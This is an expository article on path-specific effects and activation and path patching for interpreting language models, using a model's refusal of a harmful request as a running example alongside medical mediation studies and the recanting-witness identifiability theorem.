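# Isolating single computational routes in language models with path-specific effects

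## How a language model can be read as a causal graph

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what neural networks do by examining the computations inside them. In language models, the programs behind chatbots, researchers try to trace a behaviour back to particular internal parts and the connections between them. A common case is refusal, as when someone asks a model for a letter that threatens a landlord and the model declines. Suppose researchers have found one pattern of internal activity that accompanies harmful requests and another that accompanies refusals. The first pattern may have caused the second, and the second may have caused the refusal. But the word "threatens" might also have led the model to decline through another route that involved neither pattern.

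The cause of a model's refusal affects how far anyone can rely on it. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a concept of toxicity mediated the refusal or whether a superficial correlate did, such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect a model that uses the concept of toxicity to behave far more safely on unfamiliar requests. The path-specific effect, a quantity from causal statistics, measures what one route contributes. To use it on a language model, one must first represent the model as a graph, so that the routes are defined.

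### What happens in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every token that could come next. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. The model writes a reply by adding one token to the text after each pass, so a long refusal takes many passes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that most current methods explain only a single token. Studies of refusal therefore tend to examine how the reply opens, for example with "I can't" or "Sure".

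Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and feedforward layers. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then uses them to mix information from those positions. Feedforward layers apply a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. If "threatens" appears in the middle of the request, its influence on the first word of the reply must pass through at least one attention head, because no other component moves information between positions.

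What makes the architecture convenient for tracing routes is that components add to the vectors and do not overwrite them. Write h for the vectors after a given layer. With the normalisation steps left out, layer ℓ computes

h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + Feedforwardₗ(h′)

so that at any depth h equals the original token vectors plus the output of every component so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds to it stays there until another layer cancels it. A head in layer 3 can therefore affect layer 20 directly, without help from the sixteen layers between them.

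The effects of these contributions on later components may not be additive, however, because each component applies a nonlinear function to all or part of h. Its response to one contribution can therefore depend on all the others. Layer normalisation adds to this dependence by rescaling the stream before each component. For a fixed input, one can treat the rescaling as a constant, as Barez and colleagues do, but a patch changes the vector and therefore the scale.

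### Features

Harmful intent is not a component, so something else has to stand for it in the graph. The usual candidate is a feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal bearing on it. In the simplest case the structure is a direction, a vector d of length one. The strength of the feature is then the projection d·h, a single number. To set that strength to a new value v, one replaces h by

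h + (v − d·h)d

which changes h along d and leaves it alone at right angles to d.

Finding d takes work because the coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, which leaves infinitely many directions to choose from. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers usually pick a direction by training a classifier or an autoencoder on the activations, and a different training procedure may yield a different direction. A feature in a causal graph is therefore already a hypothesis about how the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues warn, for example, that a direction used to steer a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

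### From computation to graph

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from the values of the others. Variable A is a parent of B, and the graph has an arrow from A to B, if changing A changes B under at least one setting of the remaining variables. A forward pass fits this definition. Every component computes its output from earlier outputs, so the arrows never form a loop and the graph is a directed acyclic graph. Each input fixes the value of every variable without noise, and every variable can be observed. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables with perfect precision.

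The computation does not, however, settle which graph to draw. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, work with a small case that shows why. Take a network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

Y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

If the nodes are x, f₀, f₁ and Y, the graph has four routes from input to output: directly, through f₀ only, through f₁ only, and through f₀ and then f₁. Merging the first layer into one node, A = x + f₀(x), leaves two routes, A→Y and A→f₁→Y. Merging everything leaves one. All three graphs describe the same function, so which routes exist depends on how we choose to draw the graph.

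Each additional residual block doubles the number of routes, since a route can pass through the block or skip it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test subject, has twelve layers of two blocks each, which makes 2²⁴ or about 17 million routes, even without separating heads or token positions. There are fewer edges than routes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) searches a graph of GPT-2 Small with about 32,000 edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) observes that the number of edges rises with the square of the number of nodes.

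How finely to divide a model into nodes is a practical choice, and Mueller and colleagues review the options. Whole layers are few and easy to test, but each does so many things that learning "layer 14 matters" explains little. Heads are still easy to list, but they too tend to do several things. Single neurons are the smallest parts of the network, yet many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Directions often correspond better to concepts people can name, but finding them requires the search described above. To make a direction into a node, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite an activation as the sum of its projection onto the direction and the remainder. This doesn't change the model's behavior, but it lets each part have its own arrows.

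Two operations make a causal graph coarser. Marginalisation, as Geiger and colleagues use the term, removes a variable and links its parents directly to its children. Merging combines several variables into one, which can create a loop in a graph that had none. Suppose a harmful-intent feature appears in layers 8 to 20 and a refusal feature appears in layer 14. If a researcher treats the harmful-intent feature as one variable, arrows run both ways between the two features, because harmful intent in the early layers can influence refusal, and refusal can influence harmful intent in the later layers. Tying each feature to one layer and one token position avoids this problem.

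The choice of nodes also determines what "direct" means. Conmy and colleagues point out that a graph's connectivity defines which interactions count as direct and which as mediated. If A influences B directly in a graph, the influence passes through no other node in that graph, though it may pass through many components that the graph omits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, encounter the same dependence when they try to define what it means for two models to work the same way. A definition that doesn't specify a level of abstraction gives pathological results, so they tie every interpretation to a chosen level.

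### Four variables and four routes

For the refusal question, a graph with four variables is enough:

- X is the request. It takes two values, a harmful request (X = 1) and a benign one that matches it closely (X = 0), such as a letter that threatens a landlord and a letter that thanks one.
- H is the strength of the harmful-intent feature at one layer and position.
- R is the strength of the refusal feature at a later layer.
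- Y is the model's preference for a refusing opening over a complying one, for instance the log-probability of "I can't" minus that of "Sure".

Harmfulness (H) and refusal (R) get separate nodes because *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) both report nearly orthogonal directions for the two in models they examined.

The graph has six arrows: X→H, X→R, X→Y, H→R, H→Y and R→Y. In equations,

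H = f_H(X)

R = f_R(X, H)

Y = f_Y(X, H, R)

We can compute these functions by running the model, without estimating them from data. To get f_R(X, H), we run the model on request X, overwrite H with the chosen feature strength and record R. To get f_Y, we overwrite both H and R and record Y.

The shape is that of the two-layer network above, with H in the place of f₀ and R in the place of f₁, and so there are again four routes from X to Y:

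- X→Y: the request affects the opening through computations that bypass both features.
- X→H→Y: the harmful-intent feature affects the opening without the refusal feature.
- X→R→Y: the request changes the refusal feature by some means other than H, perhaps through alarming vocabulary.
- X→H→R→Y: the request changes the harmful-intent feature, which changes the refusal feature, which changes the opening.

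The route to isolate is the last one, which is what people usually mean when they say that a model refused because it recognised harmful intent.

Marginalisation has removed the rest of the network from this graph, so every arrow stands for many computations. H→R may run through dozens of attention heads and feedforward layers. If someone later found a third feature between H and R, perhaps one for "this breaks a rule", and added it as a node, the target route would split into one route through the new feature and one around it. The original claim would still be true, but less detailed than it could be.

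A poor choice of H is a more serious problem. If the direction captures only half of what the network represents about harm, the other half still affects R, but its effect is counted under X→R because it does not pass through H. A small effect along the target route could then mean either that harmful intent hardly matters to refusal or that the researcher found only part of the feature.

### Patching a node

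The standard experiment on such a graph is activation patching, which replaces an internal value during a run and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter chooses two similar prompts, a source and a base, that lead to different behaviour, then runs the model on the source prompt and saves its internal values. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the base prompt, replaces a chosen value with the saved one, lets the run continue and compares the output with that of an unpatched run. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Here the source prompt could ask for the threatening letter and the base prompt for the letter of thanks, and the patch would copy the value of H from the source run into the base run. If the model is now more likely to refuse to thank a landlord,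 the harmful-intent feature has some causal influence on refusal.

The choice of prompts determines what the patch can detect. Anything the two prompts share, such as a request for a letter, has the same value in both runs, so the patch can only transfer differences between them. If the harmful prompts in an experiment are also longer or ruder than the benign ones, and H responds to rudeness, the patch transfers that too, and the result no longer reflects harm alone. X therefore needs a closely matched pair of prompts, and researchers average over many such pairs.

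Even with perfect prompts, a patch to H tests more than the target route. The new value enters the residual stream and reaches every later component that depends on H, so R changes, and Y changes both directly and through R. The patch therefore switches two of the four routes to their source values, X→H→Y and X→H→R→Y, while X→Y and X→R→Y still carry the base prompt. A patch to R also switches two routes, X→R→Y and X→H→R→Y, because the saved value of R already includes H's contribution from the source run. Each patch switches the target route along with another one, so neither isolates it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same ambiguity for three components, where plain patching gives the same results whether A affects the output through B or affects it directly while B only boosts or dampens the signal.

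Two invented models make the problem concrete. In both, H = X. The rest is:

- Model A: R = X + 3H and Y = 3X + H + R
- Model B: R = 3X + H and Y = X + 3H + R

| Run | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt (X = 0), no patch | 0 | 0 |
| Base prompt with H from the source run | 4 | 4 |
| Base prompt with R from the source run | 4 | 4 |
| Source prompt (X = 1), no patch | 8 | 8 |

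The two models give identical results on these four measurements, but the target route contributes 3 of the 8 units in model A and 1 of the 8 in model B. Patching H and R together distinguishes the models, because Y is 5 in model A and 7 in model B. Finding the target route's contribution from those totals requires subtraction, though, which is safe here only because both models are weighted sums. Path patching measures this contribution directly by sending the source value of H to R alone, while Y continues to receive the base value of H. Y is then 3 in model A and 1 in model B.

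## What a path-specific effect measures

The 3 units in model A and the 1 unit in model B are path-specific effects. Each is the change in Y when the target route carries the value from the harmful request and the other three routes carry the value from the benign one. The coefficients give these effects directly in both models, but they no longer do so when parts of a network multiply each other's signals. The same route can then have more than one effect.

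Statisticians developed the definitions for studies of people, to learn how a drug or policy produces its result. They began with a single variable between cause and outcome, called a mediator.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose X is a drug, Z is a mediator that the drug influences, and Y is the patient's recovery, which may depend on both. Y(1) stands for the value Y would take if X were 1, and Z(1) for the value Z would take. Y(1, z) is the value of Y if X were 1 and someone also set Z to z. These expressions are counterfactuals: they describe what would happen under a treatment, whether or not the patient had it. The total effect is

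Y(1) − Y(0)

with Z free to respond to the drug.

A direct effect leaves out whatever passes through Z. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) distinguishes two versions. The controlled direct effect, Y(1, z) − Y(0, z), holds Z at a value the researcher picks. The natural direct effect, Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0), holds Z at the value it would have without the drug.

Pearl uses an imaginary patient to show how natural and controlled direct effects differ. A drug causes headaches, so the patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and non-recovery as 0, the natural direct effect is 0, because an untreated patient takes no aspirin and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect is 1 if the researcher gives aspirin in both conditions.

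The natural indirect effect is Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0). In the first term, the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. This term is a nested counterfactual, which is the value a variable would take if one of its causes had the value it would have had under a different input. An indirect effect has no controlled version because isolating it would require blocking the direct arrow, which has no variable on it to hold constant. Holding Z constant would block the indirect path instead.

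Pearl shows that some practical decisions depend on these quantities. Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to stop the drug from causing headaches and asks whether the drug will still work. A trial that gives everyone the same dose of aspirin doesn't answer this question, because patients will still take aspirin for headaches that have other causes. The manufacturer has removed only the causal path from drug to headache, so it needs the natural direct effect.

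The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. If the drug and the aspirin work for Pearl's patient only when taken together, the natural direct and indirect effects are both 0, but the total effect is 1. Both natural effects are measured from the untreated state, so neither captures the joint part. If we instead measure the direct effect with aspirin at its treated level, it is Y(1) − Y(0, Z(1)) = 1, and the two effects add up to the total. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) had already separated direct from indirect effects. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018), Robins and Greenland called an effect "pure" if the rest of the system stays as it would be at X = 0 and "total" if it stays as it would be at X = 1.

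### A value for every arrow

With two mediators, dividing an effect into "direct" and "indirect" parts is too coarse. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial that offered unemployed people a workshop on job-search skills. The workshop may raise people's confidence, which may help them find work, and both confidence and work may relieve depression. This graph has the same four routes as the refusal graph, with confidence in place of H and re-employment in place of R. The indirect effect through re-employment combines two of the routes, since some people may have found work because they had gained confidence and others for different reasons.

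To single out one route, Pearl assigns values to arrows instead of to variables. The researcher selects the arrows that are to transmit the change. Along a selected arrow, a variable receives its parent's current value. Along every other arrow, it receives the value the parent would have had on the base prompt. For the target route the selected arrows are X→H, H→R and R→Y, and the equations of the refusal graph become

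H = f_H(X)

R = f_R(0, H)

Y = f_Y(0, H(0), R)

The path-specific effect is the change in Y when X goes from 0 to 1 in this altered model. Substituting each equation into the next gives

Y(0, H(0), R(0, H(1))) − Y(0)

The first term is a two-level nested counterfactual. The inner level is the strength the refusal feature would reach on the benign request if the harmful-intent feature had its harmful strength. The outer level is how strongly the model would prefer to refuse the benign request with the refusal feature set to that strength and the harmful-intent feature at its benign strength.

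In that term, Y receives H(0) while R receives H(1). In a study of people, nobody has both values of H at once. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) say in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* that this contradiction is why researchers generally cannot determine such an effect from observed data.

An arrow left out of the selection still carries a value. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain this with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which patients then treat with antibiotics. After blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival, the patients' survival still depends on the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Similarly, switching off H→Y leaves Y with the strength that the harmful-intent feature has on the benign prompt, which may be well above zero if the letter to the landlord is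 at all sharp.

### One route, two answers

Consider a third invented model, in which the last step is a multiplication:

H = X

R = X + H

Y = R·H

On the benign request (X = 0), H, R and Y are all 0. On the harmful request (X = 1), H is 1, R is 2 and Y is 2, so the total effect is 2.

To see what each route contributes, give each one a switch that is 0 when the route carries the benign value and 1 when it carries the harmful value. Let a be the switch for X→Y, b for X→H→Y, c for X→R→Y and d for the target route. Then

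Y(a, H(b), R(c, H(d))) = (c + d)·b

The switch a drops out because X does not appear in this model's equation for Y. Four of the sixteen settings are enough for now:

| Routes that carry the harmful value | H as Y receives it | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the target route | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All except the target route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If we start from the benign request and switch on only the target route, Y does not change. The refusal feature R rises from 0 to 1, but Y multiplies it by the benign strength of H, which is 0. If we start from the harmful request and switch off only the target route, Y falls from 2 to 1. R loses one unit, and this lowers Y because Y now multiplies R by the harmful strength of H, which is not 0.

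Both numbers follow from the definition of a path-specific effect, but the two calculations take their background from different prompts. In the first, the benign request is the base prompt and the harmful request is the source prompt. In the second, these roles are reversed, and the effect is −1.

The 0 means that this route could not, by itself, make the model refuse the benign request. This matters to a researcher who worries that the harmful-intent feature will activate by mistake, trigger the refusal feature, and stop the model from writing a thank-you letter. The 1 is how much of the preference for refusing the harmful request would disappear if this route stopped carrying information about the harm. A researcher needs this number to explain why the model declined to write the threat, or to predict what an attack on this route would achieve.

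The two answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose Y were 1 if at least one route carried the harmful value, and 0 otherwise. Switching on the target route alone would change Y from 0 to 1, but switching it off alone would leave Y at 1 because the other routes would still carry the harmful value. A result of zero from one starting point therefore does not show that a route has no effect from the other.

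The share of the refusal that we attribute to the target route depends on the order in which we switch on the routes. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) shows that the total effect equals the effect along the chosen routes plus the effect along all the others, provided that the second measurement starts where the first one ended. In the example, switching on the target route and then the rest gives 0 + 2, so the target route's share is zero, while the reverse order gives 1 + 1, so its share is half.

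Steen and Vansteelandt describe how to avoid the choice by reporting the joint part separately. The target route alone contributes 0, the other routes alone contribute 1, and the remaining 1 appears only when both are on.

### Twenty-four ways to divide the total

The same difficulty gets worse when we want a separate number for each of the four routes. We can start from the benign request, switch on the routes one at a time and credit each with the change it produces. The four credits always add up to the total effect, but each route's credit can depend on the order of switching. In the example, the 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) produce four different divisions of the total effect. X→Y always receives 0, so the table leaves it out.

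| When X→H→Y is switched on | X→H→Y | X→R→Y | Target route | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both of the other routes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| After X→R→Y, before the target route | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| After the target route, before X→R→Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After both of the other routes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The target route receives 1 unit in twelve orders and 0 in the other twelve, depending only on whether X→H→Y is already on.

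*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) works out the general case for two mediators in causal order. Its example is the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure, with body mass and a liver enzyme as the mediators. Each of the four routes has eight possible effects, because the other three can each be on or off when the researcher switches that route. Choosing one effect per route gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Exactly 24 of them equal the total effect in every model, one for each order in which the routes can be switched. A third mediator raises the number of routes to eight and the number of orders to 40,320.

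Measuring every route from the same starting point does not produce one of those 24 sums. In the example, the total effect is 2. Switching on each route alone from the benign request adds 0, so the four effects sum to 0. Switching off each route alone from the harmful request subtracts 0, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 4. Daniel and colleagues note that earlier researchers had expressed each route's effect as a proportion of the sum measured from X = 0, which in this example would mean dividing by zero.

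One response is to average each route's effect over all the orders, a method Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings. The averages are 1 for X→H→Y, ½ for X→R→Y and ½ for the target route, which add up to 2. But the target route never changes Y by ½ in any experiment on this model. It changes Y by 0 or 1, depending on X→H→Y. Daniel and colleagues define a similar average and know of no intuitive interpretation for it when there are two or more mediators. They advise also reporting how much the separate effects vary.

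The problem also arises in medical trials. In *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a trial that gave 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes either the drug liraglutide or a placebo. A patient might die after a cardiovascular event, after damage to small blood vessels, after both in either order, or after neither. Deng and colleagues imagine patients whose risk of moving from one state to the next comes from the drug group for some transitions and from the placebo group for others. Unlike the nested counterfactual above, this uses the risks of a group rather than the values each person would have had. The effect of switching one path still depends on whether the remaining risks come from the placebo group or the drug group, and Deng and colleagues too suggest averaging over the orders in which the paths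 can be switched so that the path effects add up to the total.

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) instead gives interactions their own terms. In the example, multiplying out (c + d)·b gives bc + bd. One unit of the effect needs X→H→Y and X→R→Y together, another needs X→H→Y and the target route together, and no route contributes anything alone. For a model this small, that description seems more informative than any of the 24 divisions, though the number of possible interaction terms grows quickly with the number of routes.

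The order of the switches doesn't matter when the formula for Y is a sum with a separate term for each switch. In Model A, Y = 3a + b + c + 3d, so the target route adds 3 whatever the other routes carry. In Model B, Y = a + 3b + 3c + d, so it always adds 1. In any model that consists only of weighted sums, a route's effect is the product of the weights along it, times the change in X.

A model can fail this condition without explicitly multiplying features. If R = X + H and Y = R², then Y is (c + d)². The target route adds 1 when X→R→Y is off and 3 when it is on, because the two routes meet at R before the squaring. A nonlinear f_H would not cause this failure, because H depends only on X, so nothing else can combine with X inside that function.

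The scale of measurement also matters. Suppose two routes each add 2 to the log-probability of "I can't" minus that of "Sure", starting from 0. Each route then contributes 2, whichever is switched on first. But if the model had to choose between the two openings, its probability of picking "I can't" would rise from 50% to 88% with one route on and to 98% with both. On this scale, the first route switched on contributes 38 percentage points and the second contributes 10.

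### How a route's effect differs from similar quantities

A patch to H turns on both b and d, so Y = 1 in the multiplication example, although the target route alone gives Y = 0. Adding node effects can also count a route twice. In model A, the patches to H and R each changed Y by 4, and X→Y contributes 3, for a sum of 11. This exceeds the total effect of 8 by 3 because the target route, which contributes 3, runs through both H and R and is counted twice.

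Some studies of language models report both a node's overall effect and its direct effect. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) looks for the components that lead a model to refer back to two entities with a plural pronoun. It measures each component's overall effect by activation patching. Its path patching experiments then restore the later components to their original values, so any remaining drop in the probability of the plural is due to the component's direct effect. In model A, restoring the later components reduces the effect of H from 4 to 1. The remaining 1 is the effect through H→Y, not through the refusal feature.

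A connection may have no effect between two particular prompts, because an arrow only requires one variable to affect another under at least one setting of the other variables. A chain of real connections may also transmit nothing from end to end. If harmful intent raises the refusal feature from 0 to 1, but the feature affects the model's opening only above 2, then H→R and R→Y are both real connections, but the target route has no effect on the opening.

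Conversely, a total effect can be zero because the effects along two routes cancel. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* analyses a standard example from philosophy in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects were equally large, the pill would leave the overall risk unchanged. A harmful request could likewise push a model towards refusing along one route and away from refusing along another.

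Holding a mediator constant measures a controlled direct effect instead of a path-specific effect. If we hold H at a strength h in the multiplication example, Y becomes (X + h)·h, so changing the request from benign to harmful changes Y by h. The effect is 0 for h = 0, 1 for h = 1 and 5 for h = 5, although neither request produces an H of 5. The target route contributes nothing to any of these effects, because H no longer changes with the request and so can't transmit the change to R. Holding R constant would also block the route, so both features must be free to vary when we measure it.

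## When experiments can reveal a path-specific effect: the recanting witness

The target route's effect depends on H(0) and H(1) together, and no trial on people, however large, can observe both in the same person. Researchers can still work out some path-specific effects by combining results from different groups of people, and Avin and colleagues proved which effects can be worked out this way.

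### The theorem

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, we need two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on all the data, but give the quantity different values. Avin and colleagues assume the data include the results of every experiment that sets some of the variables and records the others, plus observations made without setting any. No real study collects that much data. If an effect is not identifiable even from all of this, no further experiment of this kind can determine it.

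The theorem assumes that the causal graph has no loops and that researchers know the graph. They don't need to know the functions that determine each variable from its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything else that varies between people. The noise terms are independent, and each enters only one variable's equation, so the variables have no hidden common causes. The proof also requires every variable to have a finite number of values.

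Now select the arrows that are to transmit the change from a cause A to an outcome Y. A variable W, other than A itself, is a recanting witness if all of these paths exist:

- a path from A to W along selected arrows
- a path from W to Y along selected arrows
- a path from W to Y that includes an unselected arrow

Under the assumptions above, the path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. W is called a recanting witness because on one path it takes the value it would have if A were 1, and on another the value it would have if A were 0, like a witness who changes their story.

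Steen and Vansteelandt look for witnesses only among the variables that A affects directly. This gives the same results as looking among all variables, because the selected path from A to a witness further down must first pass through one of these variables, and that variable can also reach Y by both selected and unselected paths.

In the refusal graph, only H can be a recanting witness. Of the four switches in Y(a, H(b), R(c, H(d))), b controls the route X→H→Y and d controls the target route. H is a recanting witness whenever b and d differ, which happens in eight of the sixteen settings. If the data came from people, each seen under one value of X, we could identify the effect of X→Y alone, of X→R→Y alone, or of both routes through H together. We could not identify the effect of the target route alone, or of everything that passes through R. Researchers can then compute bounds, test how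 the answer varies with extra assumptions, or, as Steen and Vansteelandt suggest, settle for the effect of a bundle of routes that has no recanting witness.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A small example shows why a witness causes this failure. Let A be the cause, Z the first mediator, M the second and Y the outcome, corresponding to X, H, R and Y in the refusal graph. Let U be the result, 0 or 1, of a separate fair coin toss for each person.

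- First model: Z = U
- Second model: Z = U xor A, which means that A = 1 turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0
- Both models: M = Z, and Y = 1 if M equals Z, otherwise Y = 0

The graph also allows arrows from A to M and from A to Y, but they do nothing here.

| Experiment | Result in both models |
|---|---|
| Set A | Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, M = Z, Y = 1 |
| Set Z | M = Z, Y = 1 |
| Set M | Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = 1 when Z happens to match M |
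| Set Z and M | Y = 1 if they match, Y = 0 if they don't |

Setting A as well doesn't change the last three results, and setting Y doesn't affect the other variables. If nobody sets anything, Z takes each of its two values with probability 1/2 in both models, both among people with A = 0 and among those with A = 1. So every experiment gives the same distributions in both models.

Now let the route A→Z→M→Y carry the value 1 while every other route carries 0. M receives Z(1) and Y receives Z(0), so Y is 1 only if those two values are equal. They are equal for everyone in the first model, so Y is always 1, but they differ for everyone in the second, so Y is always 0. Since Y is 1 for everyone in both models when A = 0, the effect of the route is 0 in the first model and −1 in the second.

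If A were the job-search workshop and Z confidence, the workshop would change nobody's confidence in the first model, and in the second it would make every doubtful person confident and every confident person doubtful. In both models, half the participants are confident with or without the workshop, so the trial can't distinguish them. A third model could have the workshop reverse the confidence of a randomly chosen fraction of people. The experiments would still give the same results, and the effect of the route would be minus that fraction. The data are therefore consistent with every value from 0 to −1.

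The pair of models that Avin and colleagues use in their proof avoids an objection one might raise to the pair above, that the two models don't really share a graph because A has no effect on Z in the first. Their noise term has three equally likely values. In one model, changing A from 0 to 1 raises Z for a third of people and lowers it for the other two thirds. In the other, it lowers Z for a third and leaves everyone else unchanged. In both, Z is 1 for two thirds of people when A = 0 and for one third when A = 1. M copies Z, and Y is 1 unless Z, M and a separate coin toss are all 0. The total effect on the probability that Y = 1 is −1/6 in both models, but the route through Z and M contributes +1/6 in the first and 0 in the second.

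What the experiments fail to supply is a single ingredient. Write φ(z, z′) for the average of Y when A is 0, Y receives the value z from Z, and M receives the value z′. Researchers can work out φ from experiments that set Z and M. The average outcome with only the target route switched on is then

Σ φ(z, z′) · P(Z(0) = z and Z(1) = z′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The second factor says how often a person who would have z without the cause would have z′ with it. Experiments reveal how common each value is under each condition, but not how the values pair up within people.

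The pairing matters only if φ does something other than add its two arguments. If Y were a weighted sum of Z and M, and M a weighted sum of its own causes, we would need only the averages of Z(0) and Z(1). Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception in which a witness does no harm. Le and colleagues show that a linear model of the outcome is sufficient if it contains no product of Z and M. They also give a case in which such a product is harmless. There, Z and M follow linear equations, so A has the same effect on Z for everyone with the same background, and Z(1) can be calculated from Z(0). Linear models of mediation remain common, especially in psychology, and they give an estimate whether or not a witness is present. When one is present, the estimate depends on an assumption about how people differ that a randomised trial alone does not justify.

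### Why an effect without a witness is identifiable

The AZT example from the previous section contains an effect of each kind. AZT can cause headaches as well as pneumonia, and patients take painkillers for the headaches and antibiotics for the pneumonia. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers.

Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. We block the arrow from painkillers to survival. But painkillers affect nothing else, so blocking the arrow from headaches to painkillers would have the same result. Headaches affect nothing except painkillers, so we can move the block again, to the arrow from AZT to headaches. Each patient now needs just one value of each variable: headaches as they would be without AZT, and everything else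 as it follows from those headaches and from AZT. The probability of survival is

Σ P(survival if AZT = 1 and headaches = h) · P(headaches = h if AZT = 0)

with the sum over the possible values h. One group of patients can supply the first factor and a different group the second. We may multiply them because the noise behind headaches is independent of the noise behind the other variables.

If we ask the same question about antibiotics, we can move the block from the arrow between antibiotics and survival to the arrow between pneumonia and antibiotics. We can't move it any further back, because pneumonia also affects survival directly, and that arrow has to carry the effect of AZT. Pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness. We would need to know how often patients who get pneumonia with AZT would also have had it without AZT.

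The general proof repeats these moves, and deletes any block made redundant by one further upstream, until nothing changes. If there is no witness, every remaining block lies on an arrow that leaves the cause. The effect then splits into one factor for each variable, and experiments can determine each factor. If there is a witness, the formula contains the joint probability of its two values. Avin and colleagues use their pair of models to show that no experiment determines this probability, and choose the downstream functions so that the difference between the models reaches Y. They then show that the problem remains in larger graphs with more arrows or blocks.

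A study of HIV treatment in Nigeria shows what researchers can learn when they choose a route without a witness. As Steen and Vansteelandt describe it, Miles and colleagues wanted to know how much of the effect of antiretroviral drugs on the virus depended on whether patients kept taking them. Toxic side effects influence both adherence and the virus, so toxicity would be a witness for everything that passes through adherence. The researchers therefore set aside the adherence that toxicity explains and studied the route A→M→Y, where A is the treatment, M adherence and Y the outcome. With Z for toxicity, and leaving out background characteristics, the distribution they needed is

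Σ P(Z = z | A = 0) · P(M = m | A = 1, Z = z) · P(Y = y | A = 0, Z = z, M = m)

Toxicity stays at the value it would have under the comparison treatment. The answer helps doctors estimate how much better a regimen might work if they could make it easier to follow without making it less toxic.

### Changing where the route starts

The definition of a witness excludes the cause itself, so whether a variable is a witness depends on where the route starts. H is a witness for the target route when the cause is X. If a researcher sets H directly, H becomes the cause. One of its arrows to R and Y can then carry the new value while the other carries the old one, and no variable further down is a recanting witness.

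The coin models show the difference. If Z starts at 0 and we send the value 1 from Z to M while Y still receives 0 from Z, then M becomes 1 and Y falls from 1 to 0. The effect is −1 in both models. They agree because they differ only in how A changes Z, and this intervention doesn't involve A.

But this describes the effect of a change in confidence through employment, not the effect of the workshop. In the first coin model, the workshop changes nobody's confidence, so the route's effect is −1 if it starts at Z and 0 if it starts at A. To derive one effect from the other, we would again need to know how Z(0) and Z(1) pair up.

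### Hidden causes and subgroups

Few studies of people measure every common cause. Suppose the researchers in the coin trial never record Z. They have a treatment A, one mediator M and an outcome Y, which looks like the simplest kind of mediation, with no room for a witness. The coin U is now a hidden common cause of M and Y:

- First model: M = U, and Y = 1 if M equals U
- Second model: M = U xor A, and Y = 1 if M equals U xor A

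To find the natural direct effect of A, the researchers need Y(1, M(0)). M(0) equals U in both models, so Y(1, M(0)) is 1 in the first model. In the second, a treated person has Y = 1 only if M is the opposite of U, so Y(1, M(0)) is 0. Every experiment on A, M and Y gives the same results in both models, so even randomising A, which identifies the total effect, can't identify the natural direct effect.

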